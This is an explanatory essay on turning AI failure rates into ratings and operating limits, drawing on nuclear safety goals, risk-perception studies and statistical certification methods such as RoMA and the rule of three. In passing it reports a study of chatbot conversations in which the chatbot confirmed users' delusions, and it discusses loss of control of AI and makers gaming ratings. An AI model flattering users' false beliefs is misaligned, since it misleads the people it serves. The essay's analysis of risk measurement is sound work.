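# Expressing AI failure probabilities as ratings and operating limits

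## Failure rates, ratings and operating limits

A failure rate is how often a defined failure happens per use, per hour or per mile. Engineers use failure rates to describe aircraft engines and nuclear reactors. An assessor can measure one for an AI system by deciding what counts as a failure, running the system many times and counting the failures. Using the result to set operating limits is harder. A company might want an AI product to answer customers' questions about their bills and perhaps to issue refunds. One product is certified to make at most one serious error in 100,000 uses, and a more expensive one at most one in 1,000,000. The second figure is ten times better, but neither certificate specifies how large a refund the product may issue on its own or how long it may run before a clerk checks its work. The manager who signs the contract has to decide both.

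### One use and a year of use

Whether a failure rate of one in 100,000 is low depends on exposure, which is the number of uses, hours or miles. At a failure rate of p per use, n uses produce p × n failures on average. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes that each certificate's figure is the true rate and that everyone uses the product ten times a day.

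| Exposure | Uses | Average failures at 1 in 100,000 | Average failures at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| One person for a year | 3,650 | 0.037 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 people for a year | 3.65 million | 36.5 | 3.65 |
| 1 million people for a year | 3.65 billion | 36,500 | 3,650 |

A customer of the cheaper product has about a 3.6% chance of meeting a serious error in a year and may sensibly not think about it. A maker with a million such customers should expect a hundred errors a day. (These averages hold even when failures come in clusters. The formula for at least one failure does not, and AI failures can cluster, because every copy of a model has the same faults.)

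Whether a system looks dangerous can depend on whether its probability of harm is measured per interaction or per year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) make this point in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The probability that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, but the probability that the same system causes harm at least once in a year can be high.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with the Claude.ai chatbot from one week of December 2025. It found that 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The definition of failure matters as much as the number of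 conversations. The 0.076% figure covers conversations that could mislead someone. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048%, which Sharma and colleagues think is an undercount.

### Severity and certified bounds

Severity is how much harm one failure does. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them. The obvious method is to multiply the two for each possible harm and add up the results. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies this method to human extinction, using the world's population as the severity. He calculates that taking 0.1% off the probability that AI causes extinction would save over eight million lives in expectation.

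Multiplying probability by severity, though, can give very different risks the same score. An error that costs $10 once in 100 uses and an error that costs $1 million once in 10 million uses both average ten cents per use. A large bank could treat them alike, but a small firm could not if the second error would bankrupt it. Gasiola and colleagues argue that under the AI Act, severity in practice comes first and probability only afterwards, since the Act bans some uses of AI however unlikely the harm. They also doubt that harms to free expression or democracy can be measured in money, and suggest ranking such harms from lesser to greater instead.

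The figures on the two certificates are certified bounds, which means an assessor has shown, at a stated confidence and under stated conditions, that each product's true failure rate is no higher than its figure. Comparing the bounds does not settle which product fails less often. The product with the higher bound may be worse, or its maker may have paid for a shorter test.

The stated conditions also matter, because a failure rate is specific to an operational profile, the mix of inputs and situations a system encounters in use. In the Claude.ai data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. A companion app and a coding tool built on the same model are unlikely to have the same failure rate, so a bound for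 one would be of little use for the other.

### A target of one in a hundred million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a target for a much graver failure, losing control of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on AI companies, he asks for proof that they can reduce the annual risk to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Few people can interpret such a number, because an average of one loss of control every hundred million years is outside anyone's experience. The target also comes with no list of what a company may or may not do.

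The comparison with reactors is of limited help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history of the American goals, gives the two main figures as less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation and less than one large release of radioactive material in 1,000,000 years. Russell's target is ten thousand times stricter than the first and a hundred times stricter than the second. The American figures are also not requirements. In 1990 the commission decided against using such objectives as licensing standards because the estimates behind them were too uncertain. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports Russell's argument with a different number, a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown, which is the American figure for a large release.

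One problem is that the nuclear figures have a unit of exposure, the reactor-year, and Russell's does not. A hundred reactors that exactly met the core-damage figure would together average one such accident a century. A reader cannot tell whether a target for "annual risk of control loss" applies to each AI system, each company or the whole world.

The failure also needs a definition. In 1973 the American nuclear regulatory staff proposed a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years, and in 1976 the regulator's advisory committee proposed the same number. But the staff meant an accident that exceeded certain radiation doses, while the committee meant one as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

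Forecasts about AI are no easier to compare. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is a little over 1% a year. This figure can't be compared directly with Russell's target, because people could lose control of AI without going extinct.

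Russell's number, one in a hundred million, is useful for one comparison. He says that company heads admit to a risk of one in ten, one in five or even one in three. He doesn't say what period those figures cover, but one in ten is ten million times higher than one in a hundred million, and a reader can grasp that difference without being able to picture either risk.

### Restating, grading and limiting

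There are three ways to make a failure rate usable: restate the number, grade it, or turn it into a limit on what the system may do.

Restating a failure rate in a different unit or as a comparison can change how people react to it, even though the rate stays the same. For a person who uses the refund product ten times a day, one failure in 100,000 uses becomes one in 27 years, and one in 1,000,000 becomes one in 274 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission restated its aim as a comparison, saying that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people nearby already face from other accidents.

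Restating a failure rate as a number of failures also requires an assumption about how much the system is used. For the *New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its results, using 4,326 searches. With the newer of two models, 91% of the summaries were accurate. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) converts this result to about 225 billion wrong summaries a year, while TechSpot converts the same study's findings to more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, or about 500 billion a year. Both start from about 5 trillion searches a year, but Chandler's total is consistent with summaries appearing on half of those searches, and TechSpot's with summaries appearing on all of them. Google disputes the study, saying it has "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

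A rating is a grade, star or letter that ranks products on a scale. It doesn't permit or forbid anything by itself. Suppose a grade B covers everything between one failure in 100,000 uses and one in 1,000,000. A product that fails nine times in a million uses then gets the same grade as one that fails twice. The Future of Life Institute's index, which grades companies' safety practices rather than failure rates, also gives different scores the same grade. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 2.67 and OpenAI 2.31, and both received a C+. A low grade in the index doesn't stop a company from selling its products. Lawmakers can separately attach rules to a grade, as the AI Act does when it imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk.

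An operating limit is a boundary on where, how long, how fast or with what stakes a system may act. A permission expresses the same boundary in terms of what the system may do. To turn a failure rate into a limit, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. If the company with the refund product accepts one chance in 1,000 of a serious error between two checks by a clerk, it can solve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.001 for n, where p is the chance of a serious error per question and n is the number of questions between checks. The cheaper product may then handle 100 questions between checks and the more expensive one 1,000. The company can set a limit on refunds in a similar way. If each error costs the whole refund and the company accepts an average loss of one cent per use, the cheaper product may issue refunds of up to $1,000 and the more expensive one up to $10,000.

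The manager can put those figures in a contract, but they depend on the company's own tolerances, which aren't listed on either certificate. A hospital would probably choose stricter tolerances and set tighter limits for the same product. A wider limit is therefore evidence of a lower failure rate only when the limits being compared are based on the same tolerance.

### When one limit is wider than another

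Aviation regulators may allow one twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from the nearest suitable airport and another up to 180. The second permission is wider because it covers every route the first covers and more. But if one self-driving car may drive on motorways in rain and another on city streets in dry weather, neither permission is wider, because neither includes the other.

An operating limit can be written as a set of situations. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, does this for the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, under which an automated system is designed to work. Shakeri describes each situation by a list of attributes and writes the ODD as a list of statements about them. In one example, the statements are that the road is a motorway,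 there are no pedestrians, and the speed is below 60 km/h. The ODD is the set of all situations in which every statement is true. Speeds are ordered, so a limit of 95 km/h includes every speed allowed by a limit of 60 km/h. Road types have no order unless someone defines one, so "greater than motorway" has no meaning without that definition.

One limit is wider than another when it permits everything the other permits and more. Limits on a single quantity, such as minutes or euros, can always be ranked. When limits cover several quantities, one is wider only if it permits at least as much of every quantity and more of at least one. According to heise online's *Autonomous driving*, Germany's motor transport authority raised the speed at which certain Mercedes cars may drive themselves on motorways from 60 to 95 km/h. With the other conditions unchanged, that is a wider limit. BMW's comparable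 system stops at 60 km/h, according to the BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving*, but the company advertises in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* that it works reliably in the dark. A system that could drive at 95 km/h only in daylight would have neither a wider nor a narrower limit than BMW's. Likewise, neither limit is wider when one AI agent may spend $50 at a time for eight hours and another may spend $500 at a time for one hour.

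Conditions that an operating limit doesn't mention need care. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that doesn't mention an attribute allows all of its values, so a limit that doesn't mention rain allows operation in rain. A maker can then appear to offer a wider limit than another maker's by leaving conditions out.

A particular buyer can often choose between operating limits that can't be ranked in general. Someone who drives only in town, in a dry climate, will choose the car permitted on dry city streets. A buyer with mixed needs could rank the limits by the share of their journeys each one covers, but the ranking would apply only to that buyer. This method is unfinished even for cars. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) leaves to future research how to measure how fully an ODD covers the conditions a vehicle actually meets.

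### What a translation keeps and what it rewards

A rating or operating limit derived from a failure rate should keep the information that a decision needs, whether the machine is an airliner, a refrigerator or a chatbot. A shopper comparing ten similar products may need only a letter grade. The manager with the refund product needs a number of uses and a sum of money. A regulator judging whether the number of errors across a million users is tolerable needs the rate with its unit, the exposure and the severity, and cannot recover any of these from a grade of B.

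Translating failure probabilities into grades also creates incentives for makers. Sharp grade boundaries encourage makers to design products that just qualify for a better grade, which is known as a threshold effect. Some makers may go further and game the rating by improving the measured result without a matching improvement in use. Gasiola and colleagues warn of a version they call "risk hacking". The AI Act lets providers judge for themselves that a system in one of its listed high-risk areas poses no significant risk. A provider who estimates probability by counting past harms then has a reason to collect little data, since having no recorded harms gives an estimate of zero.

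A regulator could instead ask for the upper end of the confidence range, a cautious option that they also describe. This reverses the incentive, because the upper end is high when there is little data. A maker who wants a wider limit then has to test more or build a product that fails less. The only shortcut left is to test on easier questions than customers will ask.

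## How people read small probabilities

The two certificates for the refund product differ by a factor of ten, but many buyers probably would not register the difference, so it would not affect their decisions. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) asked people how much they would pay to insure against an unlikely loss. Many offered nothing, and many others offered surprisingly large sums. When the researchers left the probability ambiguous and made it 1,000 times higher, the offers hardly changed. People's worry about the loss explained their offers much better than their estimates of its probability did.

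Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser call this probability neglect. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* they argue that people may value removing two frightening risks almost equally even if one is 20 times as likely as the other. In one of their experiments, law students said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others, the same two figures as in the certificates. Students who read a plain description offered more to remove the larger risk. Among those who read a vivid description of the cancer, the median offer was the same for both risks.

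Other people treat a tiny probability as zero. According to *High Stakes Decision Making*, before the 1984 Bhopal disaster chemical companies thought such an accident was so unlikely that they ignored the possibility.

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, gave laypeople the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to do this, in particular other scenarios on the same probability scale. Their explanation is that a number is hard to evaluate alone if the reader has no sense of what counts as high or low. Hardly anyone knows whether one serious error in 100,000 uses is a lot for a chatbot, though most people could make that judgment about a $40 lunch.

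### Ratio bias and its critics

People sometimes choose a lower chance of winning when it comes with a larger number of winning items. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) offered people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held 10 beans, one of them red, and the large bowl held 100. When 9 beans in the large bowl were red, giving a 9% chance rather than 10%, 61% and 54% of participants in two experiments preferred it. When only 5 were red, half the chance of the small bowl, 23% and 34% still chose the large one.

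Psychologists call this preference ratio bias. Reyna and Brainerd attribute it to *denominator neglect*, paying too much attention to the top number of a ratio and too little to the bottom one. The same error can appear in judgments of danger. *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009) describes an experiment by Yamagishi in which people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is almost twice as high.

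Economists have challenged the jelly-bean result. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, point out that earlier experimenters often watched psychology students choose, told some of them to follow their gut feeling, and offered stakes of only a few cents. In their own first experiment, 166 people in Rotterdam chose anonymously, about half of them with a chance of winning €80. Only 23% preferred a 9 in 100 chance to a 1 in 10 chance. The prize made no significant difference, so Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the low share to anonymity.

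Lefebvre and colleagues then had 78 participants in Lyon, mostly engineering and business students, make 25 choices in random order, and paid each of them for one choice. In some choices the large urn was the better bet, so picking the small urn there measured carelessness. Participants chose the large urn 7.2% of the time when it was worse, and the small urn 9.6% of the time when it was worse, so the apparent bias was no larger than the error rate. The researchers also found no bias when each person saw only one format, which is how most people see a risk figure. They doubt that policymakers need to worry about the bias.

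That conclusion is convincing for someone who is paid to concentrate, as the manager who signs the refund contract might be, but less convincing for a shopper glancing at a box. The chances of winning in the urns were also several percent, far above the failure rates on the certificates.

### One in X

A risk can seem larger when written as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000", although the two are equal. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) told 63 patients on an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya with a malaria risk written in one of these two ways. On a seven-point scale, patients who read "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8 on average and their worry at 5.2, compared with 3.1 and 4.2 for those who read "5 in 1,000". A general tendency to neglect denominators would instead make 5 in 1,000 seem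 larger. In a further experiment with 66 adults, 3 in 48 and 10 in 160 got similar ratings, which suggests that the numerator of 1 makes a risk seem larger.

Later studies confirmed the effect but found it was smaller. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five replications, three of which found no significant difference. They combined these with the original experiments, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, and estimated the effect at 0.42 standard deviations. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, tested 975 people and found an effect of 0.27. It was 0.63 when people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but only 0.19 when they answered with a number. People overestimated the risk by 6.0 percentage points when it was written as a 1-in-X ratio and by 3.5 when it was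 written as another ratio. More numerate people made smaller errors overall, but the ratio format affected them just as much.

The format can also change what people do with money. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave 1,039 people online £1 each, then let them either accept a small certain loss or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. In one version with a certain loss of 5 pence, 29% entered the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" and 46% when it was written as "5 in 100". When the certain loss was 7 pence, which made the lottery clearly better, the difference disappeared (74% and 70%). The format seems to matter most when the options are close in value.

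Researchers have not settled why a risk seems larger when it is described as a single case. In ten preregistered experiments reported in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025), people found it easier to picture "1 in 50" and think of examples of it than to do the same for "20 in 1,000". The experiments showed no sign that sympathy for the one victim caused the effect.

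Price and Matthews suggest that people judge a risk by the number that stands out, which could reconcile part of this literature. They told students that they were among 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people exposed to bacteria or a carcinogen, and gave the same probability of harm each time. The students judged their own chance of harm to be lower when more people shared the exposure. The effect disappeared in another experiment that also stated how many people would be affected. It reversed when students saw only the number affected.

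An AI company could exploit this without saying anything false by advertising its large user base and the tiny percentage of conversations that go badly wrong. A critic of the same chatbot could report thousands of bad conversations a day. Stating the number of failures and the number of uses together would guard against both framings.

### Natural frequencies

Some questions about failures involve two probabilities. Suppose the company with the cheaper refund product adds an automatic checker that flags 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound answers. Many people would say that a flagged answer has about a 90% chance of containing a serious error.

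The calculation is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Out of 1,000,000 answers, 10 contain a serious error, and the checker flags 9 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 sound answers. So only 9 of the roughly 10,009 flagged answers, fewer than one in 1,000, contain a serious error.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested the frequency format in 1995 with 60 people, mostly students. Participants reasoned correctly in 16% of problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as frequencies. A later meta-analysis found lower figures, 4% and 24%. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* examined why most people still fail. Each of 180 participants solved one problem in each format, and many converted the frequencies back into probabilities before calculating. The frequency format helps a clerk understand why most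 of the checker's alarms are false, but it does little to convey how rare 10 errors in a million answers are.

### Probability words

Describing probabilities in words spares readers the arithmetic, but readers often misjudge which probabilities the words stand for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues had 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities. The estimates were too close to 50%, meaning that volunteers read "very likely" as less likely than intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. A follow-up in 24 countries found the same pattern. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

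The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Both refund certificates and Russell's target for the probability of losing control of AI fall into it. A scale that separated them would need many more terms, which readers would have to learn.

Language models now often translate probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to pick one of seven phrases for how likely an event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models mostly chose the same phrases when given the same input again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models summary statistics did not fix this. Seven of the nine were small models, and newer ones may do better. The lowest likelihood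 tested was 5%, so the study does not show how models would describe a probability of one in a million.

### The 100-year flood

American flood maps mark the area that a "100-year flood" would cover, meaning a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance is still 1% in the year after such a flood, and the chance of at least one over a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. But the term sounds like an event that comes once a century, so a homeowner who has just been through one may feel safe for the next 99 years.

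Carmen Keller and colleagues found in 2006 that people told the risk of flooding over 30 years perceived more danger than people told the risk for one year. In a 2007 survey of residents in Austin, Texas, Heather Bell and Graham Tobin compared four descriptions of flood risk: "100-year flood", a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. They found that residents who understood the uncertainty did not necessarily see a need for protection, so a homeowner may explain the 1% correctly and still not buy flood insurance.

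People can misread AI failure rates in the same way. A customer could take the cheaper refund product's average of one error in 27 years as a guarantee of 27 years without an error. The table shows the two certificates in several forms, assuming that each bound is the true rate and that failures are independent.

| Form | Cheaper product | More expensive product |
|---|---|---|
| One in X | 1 in 100,000 uses | 1 in 1,000,000 uses |
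| Fixed denominator | 10 in 1,000,000 uses | 1 in 1,000,000 uses |
| Average gap at ten uses a day | 27 years | 274 years |
| Chance of at least one error in ten years | 31% | 3.6% |

A 31% chance of failure within ten years and an average of 27 years between failures describe the same product, but the percentage is harder to mistake for a guarantee.

### Making tiny risks comparable

The simplest way to help readers compare small probabilities is to give them the same denominator. In the one-in-X form, the safer product has the larger number, so a hurried reader can get the comparison backwards. Writing "10 in a million" and "1 in a million" puts the difference in the numerator, where people tend to look.

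People can misjudge how much a treatment reduces risk when the groups being compared differ in size. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants were told that 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it. The drug halved the death rate, from 10% to 5%, but the reduction seems much larger to a reader who looks only at the number of deaths, which fell from 80 to 5. Among participants with low numeracy, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy. AI companies could create the same confusion by reporting one model's failures in 1,000 test questions and another's in 8,000.

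An icon array shows the whole denominator as a grid of small figures and colours in the affected ones. In the original one-in-X experiments, an array removed the effect. In the 2023 experiments with real money, it removed the difference in how likely people thought a loss was, but not the difference in what they chose. With the array, 47% entered the lottery with one losing ticket in 20, and 68% entered the one with five in 100. Arrays are also awkward for very rare failures. A grid of a million dots spaced a millimetre apart would be a metre square, with ten coloured dots for one refund product and one for the other.

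Risk ladders take up less room. A ladder lists hazards in order of probability, usually with each rung a multiple of the one below, and marks where the new risk falls. This supplies the comparison scenarios that Kunreuther and colleagues think people need. But Peter Sandman and colleagues showed in 1994 that people found a risk more threatening when it was higher on the ladder, so a company could make its product look safer by adding more dangerous hazards to the top.

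The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which puts the risks of different activities into one unit. Suppose an AI system that advises patients on doses is certified to make at most one fatal error in 10 million uses. Each use carries at most 0.1 micromorts, so a patient who consults it daily for a year takes on at most 36.5. British anaesthetists commonly tell healthy patients that about one general anaesthetic in 100,000 is fatal, which is 10 micromorts. A year of using the system could therefore be as dangerous as three or four general anaesthetics, a comparison that is easier to discuss with a doctor than a probability of one in 10 million.

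Micromorts measure only the risk of death, so they can't express the risk of a wrong refund. They also don't distinguish between people dying separately and dying together. If losing control of AI killed everyone, Russell's target of one in a hundred million a year would give each person a risk of 0.01 micromorts a year, a thousandth of the risk from one anaesthetic. Few people would consider a small chance of human extinction comparable to scattered deaths in surgery, even if the average number of deaths were the same.

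### Numbers or categories

David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, has long argued that the public can handle numbers if experts present them well and are open about what they don't know. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles, Spiegelhalter and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested the common objection that admitting uncertainty destroys trust. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is good evidence that a company can publish a confidence range without losing much trust, but it doesn't show that ranges build trust. The experiments also used facts such as migration figures, which are much easier to picture than a one-in-a-million failure.

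Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who studies how patients understand risk, has called for doctors to stop using the one-in-X format. He argues that the right precision depends on what the reader has to do. A patient choosing between two drugs may need numbers, while another may only need to know whether a test result calls for treatment. In 2009, Ellen Peters and colleagues found some support for categories in four experiments. People made more use of figures on the quality of care when labels such as "poor" or "excellent" showed what the figures meant.

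A category without its number can be very misleading. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues tested 120 heart patients who were taking statins. Some read that constipation was a "common" side effect and others that it affected 2.5% of patients. The first group estimated their own chance of constipation at 34% on average and the second at 8%. For pancreatitis, which affects 0.04%, patients who read "rare" estimated 18% and those who read the number estimated 2%. Patients who read the number were much closer, but they still overestimated the risk of pancreatitis by a factor of about 50.

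Some categories don't describe probability. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed processed meat in Group 1, its category for proven causes of cancer, which also includes tobacco. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recount that the announcement caused widespread alarm because it did not make clear that the category describes how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. An AI label reading "known to produce harmful errors" would have the same problem, because it would be true of both refund products.

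The evidence favours printing a category and its number together over printing either alone. Shoppers may still look only at the category, and choice experiments with the European energy label have studied directly whether they do. Advice tied to the specific decision a reader faces may be better than a category and number, but the adviser has to choose how much risk is acceptable.

### Reading AI accuracy figures and labels

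Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found in 2019 that a machine-learning model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, and that the effect could change after people saw how accurate the model was in practice. When failures are rare, users have little chance to correct their first impression. At ten uses a day, about 96% of the cheaper refund product's customers and 99.6% of the more expensive product's customers would see no serious error in a year, so almost all customers of either product would conclude from experience that it was flawless.

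Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for a 2023 study of certification labels, which show that an AI system has passed an audit. The labels made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about performance, which is what a failure rating describes. A label that raises trust equally in every certified product also doesn't help a buyer choose between two of them.

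AI evaluators often leave out information that a good label would need. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers test hiring tools for bias. Only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the time researchers reported results without estimating how much they might vary. Wilson and colleagues propose an AI Risk Report Card covering both the severity of harms and the uncertainty about them. They also suggest comparing probabilities with familiar events. For example, an evaluator could describe a 25% to 50% chance of a wrong answer as between the chance of getting two heads in two coin flips and the chance of getting heads in one flip. They say researchers still need to test whether the card is useful.

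None of these AI studies gave participants an operating limit, such as a $1,000 cap on refunds or a human check after every 100 questions, so they don't show whether managers would make better decisions with a limit than with a failure rate or a letter grade. A researcher could give three groups of managers the same product, each with one of these three kinds of information, and compare the losses their decisions would cause. The test would also need to check whether people understand where a limit ends, which is already a problem among drivers of partly automated cars.

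## What can be certified about an AI system's failure rate

The certificates for the two refund products are useful only if an assessor can establish that a product fails less than once in 100,000 or 1,000,000 uses. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a procedure for this in *Bounding the Black Box*. They object that the EU's AI Act and the main American risk framework tell companies to keep risk acceptable without stating an acceptable failure probability or how to check whether a system meets it. In their scheme, a public authority sets this probability, and a statistical test then shows whether a system's failure rate is below it.

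### A two-stage certificate

In the first stage, the authority sets δ, the highest failure probability it will accept. It also sets ε, which is how far an input may differ from a normal one, for instance through sensor noise or rephrasing, and still be covered. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to choosing a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents. They want the authority to publish δ and the reasons for choosing it before testing begins, so that the people affected can contest it.

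In the second stage the developer tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an outside assessor can repeat it and overturn the certificate if the result is worse.

One example is a car's emergency brake that uses a neural network to spot pedestrians. Its maximum failure rate, δ, is one in a billion per hour, a figure borrowed from aviation. This limit is divided among causes of failure such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. If the car meets condition i with frequency wᵢ and the brake fails with probability pᵢ under it, the sum of all the wᵢ × pᵢ must not exceed δ. The brake may have a higher probability of failure with a scratched lens than with ordinary noise, because scratched lenses are rarer.

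The example contains no measured failure rate, and its target is per hour while the test gives a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if any single misread image could cause a crash, the limit per image would be about one in 100 trillion. A real braking system combines many images, so the conversion would need a model of how often it misreads several in a row.

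### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Levy developed the statistical test with other colleagues. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, start from an image that a network classifies correctly and estimate how often a small random disturbance would make the network confidently wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image (10,000 in their example), changing each pixel value at random by no more than ε.
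2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard transformation that often makes them normal, and check again. If the second check fails too, the method gives no result.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a score would exceed a chosen threshold.

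In one worked example the scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so the network would confidently misclassify about 4% of the disturbed images. (Levy and Katz use δ for this threshold. Levy and Perl use the same letter both for the threshold and for the acceptable failure probability, which are different things.)

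A second tool, gRoMA (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), covers a whole category of images. The researchers ran RoMA on 100 images from each of ten categories and averaged the results for each category. Airplanes scored best at 99.91%, and cats and ships scored worst at 99.52%, which suggests failure rates of about 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 200. The researchers allowed a margin of error of five percentage points in these estimates. A certified bound has to include that margin, so the bound for airplanes would be about 5%, or 1 in 20.

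Even that margin depends on the assumption that the scores for individual images all lie within a narrow range. The researchers calculated the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from the true value. If the scores could be anywhere between 0 and 1, 100 images would support the same margin with only 39% confidence.

The score also leaves out ordinary mistakes. gRoMA measures how stable the network's correct answers are, so it skips any image the network already gets wrong, and the network misclassified 6.3% of its normal test images. A refund product that always gave the same wrong answer to a common question would not get a lower score for that error.

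The fitted curve is the weakest part of the method for very rare failures. Fewer than 13% of the test images gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 10,000 scores is usually only about four above it. The check in step 3 therefore has no data from the part of the curve that a one-in-a-billion claim depends on.

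Levy, Ashrov and Katz compared RoMA with an exact method in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025). On networks small enough for the exact method to finish within 24 hours, RoMA's results were within 1% of the true values. That is good accuracy for a system that fails 5% of the time, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a target of one in a billion. Levy and Perl tested RoMA on a language model, using random typing errors. It estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. These estimates were accurate but came with no guarantee, because the scores weren't normally distributed.

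When a system's scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until they are, or testing every possible input, which is only practical for very small ranges. They also want the certificate to list what it doesn't cover, which matters because a developer could use narrowing to leave out the inputs on which the system does badly.

### The rule of three

A simpler test needs no bell curve. The assessor draws real cases at random, runs the system on them and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

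(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one test fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7. The last column of the table is based on a clerk checking one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Bound to show (95% confidence) | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Time to check the failure-free tests |
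|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 25 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 25,000 years |

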